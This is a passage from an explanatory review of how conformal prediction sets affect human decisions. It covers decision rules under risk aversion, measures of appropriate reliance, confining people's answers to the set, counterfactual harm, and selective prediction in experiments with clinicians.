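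The 5% of patients outside the guarantee can still matter a great deal. In the example, treating for both diseases causes a loss of 200 if the patient has A, and the worst-case rule ignores this completely. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the promised limit with the average loss. The probabilities are still unknown, so they consider the least favourable ones that put at least 95% on the set. For a given action, the result is

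worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss in the set),

where the second term counts only if the worst loss outside is the larger. Treating for both then has a value of 8 + 0.05 × 192 = 17.6, and referral, at 10, becomes the best option.

Wang and Dobriban derive the rule by assuming 95% coverage for each kind of input, which conformal prediction cannot guarantee in general. They then apply it to sets with only marginal coverage. In their experiments it still reduced critical mistakes compared with the worst-case rule, especially when mistakes outside the set were heavily penalized.

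Both results treat the true label as fixed, whatever the person does. This is reasonable for photographs, but a treatment changes what happens to the patient. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore uses a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. It requires 95% coverage for the outcome of the action the person chooses. Ensuring 95% coverage for each action separately would not guarantee this, because the person may tend to choose an action exactly when its set is too optimistic. The paper shows that, under this requirement, the worst-case rule is again optimal for a risk-averse person.

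### When risk aversion makes sense

Hullman and colleagues consider risk aversion a reasonable assumption in some settings, such as medical diagnosis and treatment. They cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. In both cases, one serious possibility can matter more than several harmless ones that are more likely. A doctor may not know at first how bad the worst outcome of each option could be, but can sometimes gather more information before deciding.

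The worst-case rule is a poor fit for labelling images for a small bonus. Participants earned the same amount for every right answer and nothing for any wrong one, so their best strategy was to choose the most likely label. If the bonus depended on how far the chosen label was from the correct one in the WordNet hierarchy, the rule would offer some guidance by favouring a label that is not too far from any of the others in the set.

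### Information that the model lacks

So far, we have assumed that the doctor knows only the set and some general frequencies. In practice, organisations often keep people involved because they may have information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor who talks to the patient may notice something that isn't in the medical record. A probability that is calibrated for the record alone can then be wrong for this patient.

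Ideally, the person combines the prediction set with their own evidence. In the {B, C} example, the sets alone give A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 25% and 65%. Suppose the doctor notices a symptom that occurs in 80% of patients with B but only 20% of those with A or C. Multiplying each probability by the symptom's frequency for that diagnosis gives 0.02, 0.20 and 0.13. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 6%, 57% and 37%, so B is now more likely than C. This calculation is valid only if the symptom adds new information. If the model already used it, the doctor would count the same evidence twice.

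In the image experiments, people and the classifier were given the same photograph, so people had an advantage only when they recognised something the classifier could not. When people have no such advantage, Hullman and colleagues expect the model to do better alone. On two of the three tasks in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, people would have done better by always accepting the classifier's top label.

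A person may also notice that an image looks unusual. The model's probabilities and the coverage of its sets come from ordinary images, so they may not hold for this one. The person should then trust the set less, but how much less depends on the number of labels.

With 1,000 equally common labels, a set of 60 and 95% coverage, each label in the set is about 300 times as likely to be correct as each label outside it. If heavy blur reduces coverage to 72%, as glass blur did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, each label in the set is still about 40 times as likely. Someone with no idea what the photograph shows should choose from the set, even though coverage is far below the target. Someone who thinks they recognise an object whose label is outside the set needs less evidence to overrule the set than they would for a sharp photograph.

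With few labels, a set can lose its value much faster as its coverage falls. In the three-label example, B and C together have a prior probability of 50%. If the coverage of {B, C} fell to 50% for unusual inputs, the checking strategy would leave the person with their prior beliefs of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

### Defining appropriate reliance

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. If people with a model's help do worse than the model alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But in several experiments, most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which this definition counts as relying on it too much.

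They define the reliance level as how often the person follows the model when the two disagree:

γ = P(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's own answer).

The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how reliable each source is in such cases, and chooses the answer more likely to be right. Even this decision-maker will sometimes accept wrong advice, because they can't tell from the case that it is wrong.

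People can fall short of this benchmark in two ways. They can follow the model too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They can also follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result possible at the person's actual reliance level.

Suppose a person and a model disagree in 100 cases, the model is right in 60 and the person in 40, and the available information is enough to tell these cases apart. Always following the model gives 60 right answers, and the ideal decision-maker gets all 100. A person who follows the model 70 times could get at most 90, by following it in all 60 cases where it is right and 10 where it is wrong. If they get 66, they lose 10 right answers by relying on the model too often and another 24 by choosing the wrong cases in which to rely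 on it.

The distinction matters for how to help people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with a model's advice. The participants followed the model more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them where the model tends to fail might have helped, but a general warning to trust it less would have made little difference.

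In another experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better than the participants that always following it beat them in every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers. Experiments like this therefore provide little evidence about whether people can improve on a model.

The benchmark is harder to calculate when every input is different, as with photographs. If a researcher treats the observed outcomes as the only ones possible, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows every outcome in advance, and the benchmark is too high. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold under both estimates.

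### Why the adoption rate is not enough

A person who accepts a prediction set still has to choose a label from it. Researchers often report the adoption rate, which doesn't measure this choice. Even when the adoption rate equals the coverage, people can be behaving very differently.

Suppose 95 of 100 sets contain the true label. The table shows four people and the most right answers each could get if they always picked the best label from every set they accepted.

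| Person | Adoption rate | Most right answers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the five wrong sets | 95% | 100 |
| Accepts every set | 100% | 95 |
| Rejects 5% of sets at random | 95% | about 90 on average |
| Rejects five correct sets and accepts all five wrong ones | 95% | 90 |

Three of these people adopt the sets at a rate equal to the coverage, but only one relies on them well. Rejecting sets at random to match the coverage is even worse than accepting them all, because choosing a label outside a set that contains the true label guarantees a wrong answer.

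A more useful report would give two adoption rates, one for sets that contain the true label and one for sets that do not. The bigger the difference, the better people are at telling the two kinds of sets apart. Researchers would also need to know how often people picked the true label when it was in the set. To apply the definition by Guo and colleagues, they would also need each person's answer before seeing the set. The experiments by Cresswell and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues compared groups that saw different displays, so they do not show how any one person's answers changed.

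The limited evidence on whether people can tell good sets from bad ones is discouraging. In Babbar and colleagues' study, three sets contained only wrong labels, and participants nearly always picked a label from them anyway, although some participants may have had no better answer of their own.

### Which strategies do people seem to use?

Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used the set to narrow their options, and others used it to check their own opinion, so the group average probably mixes several strategies.

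Random picking from the sets does not fit the results, because people did far better than that on hard distorted photographs. People also fell well short of ideal use, since they often overruled the first label on easy photographs, where it was always correct. They could not have known that it was always correct, but someone who had learned how often the first label was right would have overruled it less.

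Checking has some support from an experiment on a different kind of prediction. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, asked 80 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each. Participants gave a first estimate, saw a range of prices from a simulated AI system, and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

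(revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the range − first estimate).

Someone who moves their estimate from $200,000 to $260,000 when the middle of the range is $300,000 scores 0.6. People whose first estimate was already inside the range moved much less, as one would expect if they took the range as confirmation. A second experiment with another 80 people found the same result. A range can influence someone's confidence without changing their answer, so their low score does not mean that they ignored the advice.

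Spreading belief to similar labels has less support, since RAPS sets did not bring people's wrong answers closer to the truth in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The attention-saving account fits the finding that people did best with short sets. It could be right even if people don't finish sooner, because they may use the saved effort to compare the remaining labels. None of these labelling experiments could test the worst-case rule, since they penalized every mistake equally.

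### Reliance when the model is less dependable

Studies of other displays offer more evidence on how people react when a model's advice becomes less reliable. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), an early study of this question, reported mixed results. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and identified professions from short biographies, with advice from a model on both tasks. The out-of-distribution cases were of kinds missing from the model's training data, such as younger defendants when the model had learned only from older ones.

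In the reoffending task, people agreed with the model less often on out-of-distribution cases, including when it was wrong. With its help, they occasionally did slightly better than the model alone on these cases, but not on in-distribution ones. In the profession task, people agreed with the model more often on out-of-distribution cases. So people don't reliably become more cautious about a model's predictions when cases are out-of-distribution.

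More recent experiments vary the signs of uncertainty directly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

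Advice with matching confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with reversed confidence raised it by only 2. The researchers classified 47% of cases as appropriate reliance with matching confidence and 25% with reversed confidence. This measure is based on whether people followed right advice and resisted wrong advice, so it relies on hindsight, which Guo and colleagues criticise.

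Reversed confidence led people to make both kinds of mistake more often. One index compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it, and it rose from 0.14 with matching confidence to 0.46 with reversed confidence. Another compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they corrected it, and it rose from 0.54 to 6.29. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these increases.

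Completely reversed confidence is also more extreme than what usually happens under distribution shift. The closest equivalent for prediction sets is a wrong set with only one label, which looks certain. By the earlier estimate, about a quarter of one-label sets for photographs with frost were wrong. If people react to these sets as they did to confident wrong advice, a short wrong set could do more harm than a long one, because a long set shows that the classifier is unsure.

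A prediction set can be long because the image is ambiguous, so that several labels fit it however much the model has learned. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A set can also be long because the model has seen too few similar images, which is epistemic uncertainty. Coverage is more doubtful in the second case, so a person should rely more on their own knowledge, if they have any.

People do not seem to make this distinction in practice. In the house-price experiments, they relied less on the advice as its uncertainty grew, but Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds. When both kinds were very low, people moved 88% of the way towards the middle of the range on average. When both were very high, they moved 18% of the way, and at least half of the answers did not change. *More Than Confidence Scores* (2026), an experiment with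 240 people who estimated health insurance costs, likewise found that both kinds reduced reliance.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about AI systems that prescribe medication and found that their preferences differed for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When the uncertainty was aleatoric, 71.0% preferred a summary of competing options and 15.3% preferred that the system make no recommendation. When it was epistemic, 36.9% preferred the options and 46.9% preferred no recommendation. These are stated preferences, not observed decisions, but they suggest that clinicians welcome a list of candidates more when a case is ambiguous than when it is beyond what the model can handle.

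## Should people be confined to the set, or sometimes shown no prediction?

In most experiments so far, people could choose a label outside the prediction set, so they had to judge when to trust it. Some designs remove part of that judgement by making people answer from the set, and others hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. In the largest experiment on prediction sets, people were more accurate when they had to answer from the set, but the images were like those used for calibration. If coverage falls far enough, people confined to the set do worse than people with no help. Hiding wrong predictions only partly helped clinicians, who still left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI.

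### Answering only from the set

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring people to choose a label from the set. If people can choose a label outside the set, good results depend on their knowing when to do so, and research on explanations and confidence displays has not found a reliable way to teach them this.

A designer who confines people to the set can use the error rate α to balance two causes of mistakes. Raising α makes the sets shorter and easier to choose from, but more of them leave out the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues choose the α at which people give the most right answers, instead of fixing coverage at, say, 95%.

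They estimate people's accuracy at each α from the mistakes people make without help. If C(a, y) is how often unaided people answer a when the true label is y, the estimated chance of choosing y from a set that contains it is

C(y, y) / (sum of C(a, y) over the labels a in the set).

Suppose unaided people label fox squirrels correctly 50% of the time, call them marmots 20% of the time and beavers 10%. With the set {marmot, fox squirrel}, their estimated accuracy is 0.50/0.70, or 71%. Adding "beaver" lowers it to 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%.

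A calibration set of m examples gives at most m different thresholds, so a computer can try them all. The usual marginal guarantee no longer applies, because α depends on the calibration set. The method relies instead on the guarantee for a particular calibration set, which is tight only if there are enough calibration examples. In simulations based on real people's answers, errors were about 80% lower than for people alone and more than 72% lower than for the classifiers alone. These figures depend on the formula's accuracy, since nobody in the simulations saw a prediction set.

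### Confined and free choice compared

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested confining people to the prediction set. In their experiment, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. There were 16 possible labels, all broad, such as dog, bird, chair and truck. The photographs came from a collection that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) created for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. It includes each photograph at four levels of phase noise (80, 95, 110 and 125), a distortion that scrambles where the light and dark patterns in an image fall. The experiment used only level 110, at which people recognise the object only some of the time. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

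In the confined version, people could choose only labels in the set. In the free version, an "Other" option also let them choose a label outside the set. When a set was empty, people in both versions could choose any label. The questionnaires covered every set the method could produce for each image, so the researchers could compare all possible error rates.

People confined to the set were more accurate than people with free choice at all the error rates where the system worked well. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez show this in a chart but don't state the average gap. As an explanation, they report that people with free choice found the true label outside the set less often than they failed to choose it when it was in the set. This only partly explains the result, because the failures include people who picked a wrong label from the set, and confined people make that mistake too.

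The noisy images were not out-of-distribution for the calibration set, because the researchers calibrated on 120 randomly chosen images with the same noise. They were probably not very new to the classifier either, because Steyvers and colleagues had fine-tuned it, training an existing network further for ten passes through the data. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifier's accuracy fell only from 90% at the lowest noise level to 79% at the highest, while people's fell from 90% to 60%. The experiment is therefore good evidence for confining people to the set on images that are hard for them, but only when coverage holds.

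### Finding the best error rate with fewer answers

With 120 calibration images, there are 120 thresholds to compare, and testing each one separately would take many paid answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. If a person picks the true label from a set, they would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it, and if they fail to pick it, they would also have failed with any larger set.

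Suppose someone sees {marmot, fox squirrel, beaver} and correctly answers "fox squirrel". By the assumption, they would also have been right with {marmot, fox squirrel}. A person confined to {marmot} would certainly have been wrong. One answer therefore determines the result for every threshold that gives a shorter set. The search starts with the middle threshold, so each answer determines the results for about half or more of the remaining thresholds, and roughly seven answers can replace 120. The search then drops any threshold that is clearly worse than another and repeats with the rest.

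This also limits how many right answers people lose while the search is still testing poor thresholds. The expected number lost after t of T planned answers grows no faster than √(t · log m · log T), compared with √(t · m · log T) for a standard search.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the same person would have to label the same image twice, each time as if seeing it for the first time. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead tested a weaker assumption, that on average people choose correctly from smaller sets at least as often as from larger ones, provided that both contain the true label. People's answers supported this, except on very easy images, where set size hardly mattered. Even when the researchers violated the assumption by shuffling the right and wrong answers across sets for every image, one variant of the search found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below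 the best.

### What coverage loss does to confined people

A confined person can be right only if the set contains the true label, so

accuracy = coverage × accuracy on sets that contain the true label.

Suppose people pick the true label from 90% of the sets that contain it, and that they would be right 75% of the time without help. With 95% coverage, people who must choose from the set are right 85.5% of the time, a gain of 10.5 points. If coverage falls to 72%, as it did for RAPS under glass blur, they are right only 64.8% of the time, 10.2 points less than without help. Confining them to the set improves their accuracy only if coverage is above 83.3%.

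Blur would also change the other two figures. It makes the sets longer, so people would probably pick the true label from fewer than 90% of the sets that contain it, and it lowers unaided accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no predictions were about 52% accurate on the hard distorted photographs with the longest sets, the same as people who saw RAPS sets. With 72% coverage, people confined to the set would have to pick the true label from 73% of the sets that contained it to match that accuracy.

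Choosing α for human accuracy does not solve this problem, because the search finds the best α for the images it uses. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that images and answers come from a fixed distribution and leave shifts to future work. The original proposal by Straitouri and colleagues lets experts switch the system off in extreme circumstances, but someone must then recognise those circumstances, which is the kind of judgement that confinement was meant to spare people.

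### People who would have been right alone

Even when confinement raises average accuracy, some people give a wrong answer who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They estimate it from answers that people gave without help, so they can do it before anyone uses the system. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a person who is right with the full list of labels is also right with any set that contains the true label. The rate of harm is then

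P(the unaided answer is right and the set lacks the true label).

In the example with 95% coverage, suppose people would be right without help on 60% of the images whose sets lack the true label. Confining people to the set then harms them in 3% of cases and helps them in 13.5%, which gives the net gain of 10.5 points. If coverage were 72% and people would still be right on 60% of the images whose sets lack the true label, confining them to the set would harm them in 16.8% of cases.

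If only the weaker assumption about averages holds, the harm lies between two limits. The lower limit is the same 3%. The upper limit, 26% in this example, also counts every case in which the unaided answer is wrong and the set contains the true label. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the limits is often large in real data too.

A designer can also choose the threshold to keep harm within a limit. If a threshold would have harmed h of n recorded answers, (h + 1)/(n + 1) must not exceed the limit. With 119 answers and a limit of 5%, h can be at most 5. On the noisy photographs, every threshold that excluded any labels caused some harm. The most accurate thresholds exceeded a 1% limit, so a designer who sets that limit has to give up some accuracy.

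The limit holds only on average and only for images like those used to set it. On out-of-distribution images, harm depends on whether people could have labelled the image correctly on their own. If heavy blur hides a fox squirrel from people as well as from the classifier, a set without "fox squirrel" does little harm, because people would have been wrong anyway. If the image is a clear sketch of a squirrel that the classifier cannot recognise, almost every set that omits the correct label does harm.

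### Sets built around people's mistakes

Conformal sets include labels in the order of the classifier's scores, regardless of the mistakes people tend to make. De Toni and colleagues show that such sets are not always the best for people. In their example, labels A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. People never confuse B with C, but they often mistake either of them for A, and they guess at random when A is the true label.

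People are most accurate when they choose from {B, C}. They give the right answer 60% of the time, even though this set leaves out the most likely label, A, and contains the true label only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction can return only {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} or an empty set. The best of these is the full list, which always contains the true label but gives an accuracy of 49%.

De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many labels, and even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. They instead use a greedy method that, for each k, adds the classifier's top k labels to a set one at a time, always choosing the label that raises estimated accuracy the most or lowers it the least. The method keeps the best set found at any step. By the method's own estimate of accuracy, this set is never worse than a conformal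 one.

The table gives average accuracy on the noisy photographs. All the "people" were simulated from the mistakes real people made without help. For each noise level, the conformal column uses the best error rate and the best of four nonconformity scores, which was always LAC.

| Noise level | People alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
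| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy sets improved on conformal sets by at most 1.4 points. Even that gain may be overstated, because the simulated people followed exactly the formula that the greedy method uses to predict them. On artificial data, the gains reached about 5 points when the simulated people were unreliable. In that case, the greedy sets were larger on average but much less likely to contain both the true label and the label that people most often confuse with it.

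The method needs calibrated probabilities from the classifier and a record of the mistakes people make on similar images. An unexpected blur would change both. The method may also be slow on datasets with many labels, such as ImageNet with 1,000, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of labels.

### Several experts and several rounds

When several experts label the same image, a designer can use the prediction set to decide whose answers to count. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, leave out experts whose answer is not in the set or whose record on the likely label is too weak. The remaining experts choose from the set, and usually the majority decides. This method did better than picking experts at random in simulations with recorded human labels, but the researchers did not test it with people using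 the sets. The theory also assumes that experts make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if the same blur misleads all of them.

Confinement has also worked with real people in a task that takes many steps. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent scored the burning tiles on a map, and players could choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best one. The designer sets how close with a number ε, which ranges from 0, where players can in effect only follow the agent, to 1, where they can choose freely. With the best settings, players did about 30% better than those without help and over 2% better than the agent alone, even though the agent was much better than unaided players. The sets of allowed tiles have no coverage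 guarantee, so the result supports confinement but not conformal prediction.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, studied conversations in which a person and an AI system take turns proposing sets of answers. Their algorithm limits how often the system drops a true answer the person had proposed, and how often it fails to add one the person had missed. It uses a separate cut-off for each kind of answer and adjusts both after every problem, once the true answer is known. They tested it on medical diagnosis, with language models standing in for people, and on picture puzzles, with real people. The error rates stayed within their targets, and changing the targets changed people's accuracy in predictable ways.

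This method, like Gibbs and Candès's rule for adjusting the error rate, controls only long-run averages. That control would hold even after a shift to blurred images, but the method needs the true answers, which a labelling project usually lacks.

### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

Under selective prediction, a system shows a prediction only when it expects the prediction to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. The aim is to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to follow wrong predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real ones. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary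 disease, or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 of the clinicians, the AI model gave a score for every condition. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" wherever the system withheld a score. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a missing score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

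The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would hide the prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
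| Unneeded treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed treatments. The 11-point rise in missed treatments over the cases without AI was statistically significant. Accuracy with hidden predictions did not differ significantly from accuracy without AI, but no statistical test compared the two AI groups with each other. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison with them. The results for diagnoses, the study's planned main outcome, followed a similar pattern.

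Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The scores that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

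### Advice that is sometimes missing

Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other was told that the system would advise only when its advice was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, where both groups got the same kind of advice.

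| | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between experts and non-experts was statistically significant (p = 0.016 after adjusting for other factors), but the drop among non-experts was not significant by itself. The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, and they did not need any qualifications. Wolczynski and colleagues think getting less advice made the experts more open to the advice they did get, and their exploratory results suggest the experts also made better decisions.

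Accepting more advice did not always improve people's decisions in this experiment. Every problem had two good options, and on the last two decisions the system always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, so some people only switched from one good answer to another. Where the other group's advice was withheld, the always-advised group got two recommendations, also for the alternative good option. If some of these people found that advice pointless, they may have accepted less advice later, which would have exaggerated the benefit of withholding it.

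### Withholding sets for hard out-of-distribution images

Neither experiment tested a system that must determine when to withhold its predictions. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and clinicians still did not fully match their accuracy without AI. An image-labelling system would have to detect the shift from the images, and an unusual image can still have a reliable set, as with brightened photographs. Hiding the sets for all photographs with glass blur would remove the 72% that contain the true label along with the 28% that lack it.

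Hiding the smaller sets would have lowered people's accuracy by about 21 points on Zhang and colleagues' hard distorted photographs, while hiding the larger sets would not have lowered it on average. Set size may therefore be a better basis for withholding a set than a warning that the image is unusual, although each of these groups had only ten photographs.

The rise in missed treatments may not occur in ordinary image labelling, because clinicians could leave a condition untreated when its score was missing, but someone labelling a photograph has to choose a label whether or not they see a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task that is closer to labelling. Participants saw either all of the AI's input or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

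A system that normally confines people to the set could lift this restriction for unusual images while still showing the set. Someone who recognises the squirrel could then answer "fox squirrel" even if the set lacks it, and someone who sees only a brown shape would still have a list to choose from. Coverage would no longer limit accuracy, but people would again have to judge when to leave the set. In the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, people who could leave the set did worse than those who could not, although coverage there was reliable and leaving the set was rarely a good idea.
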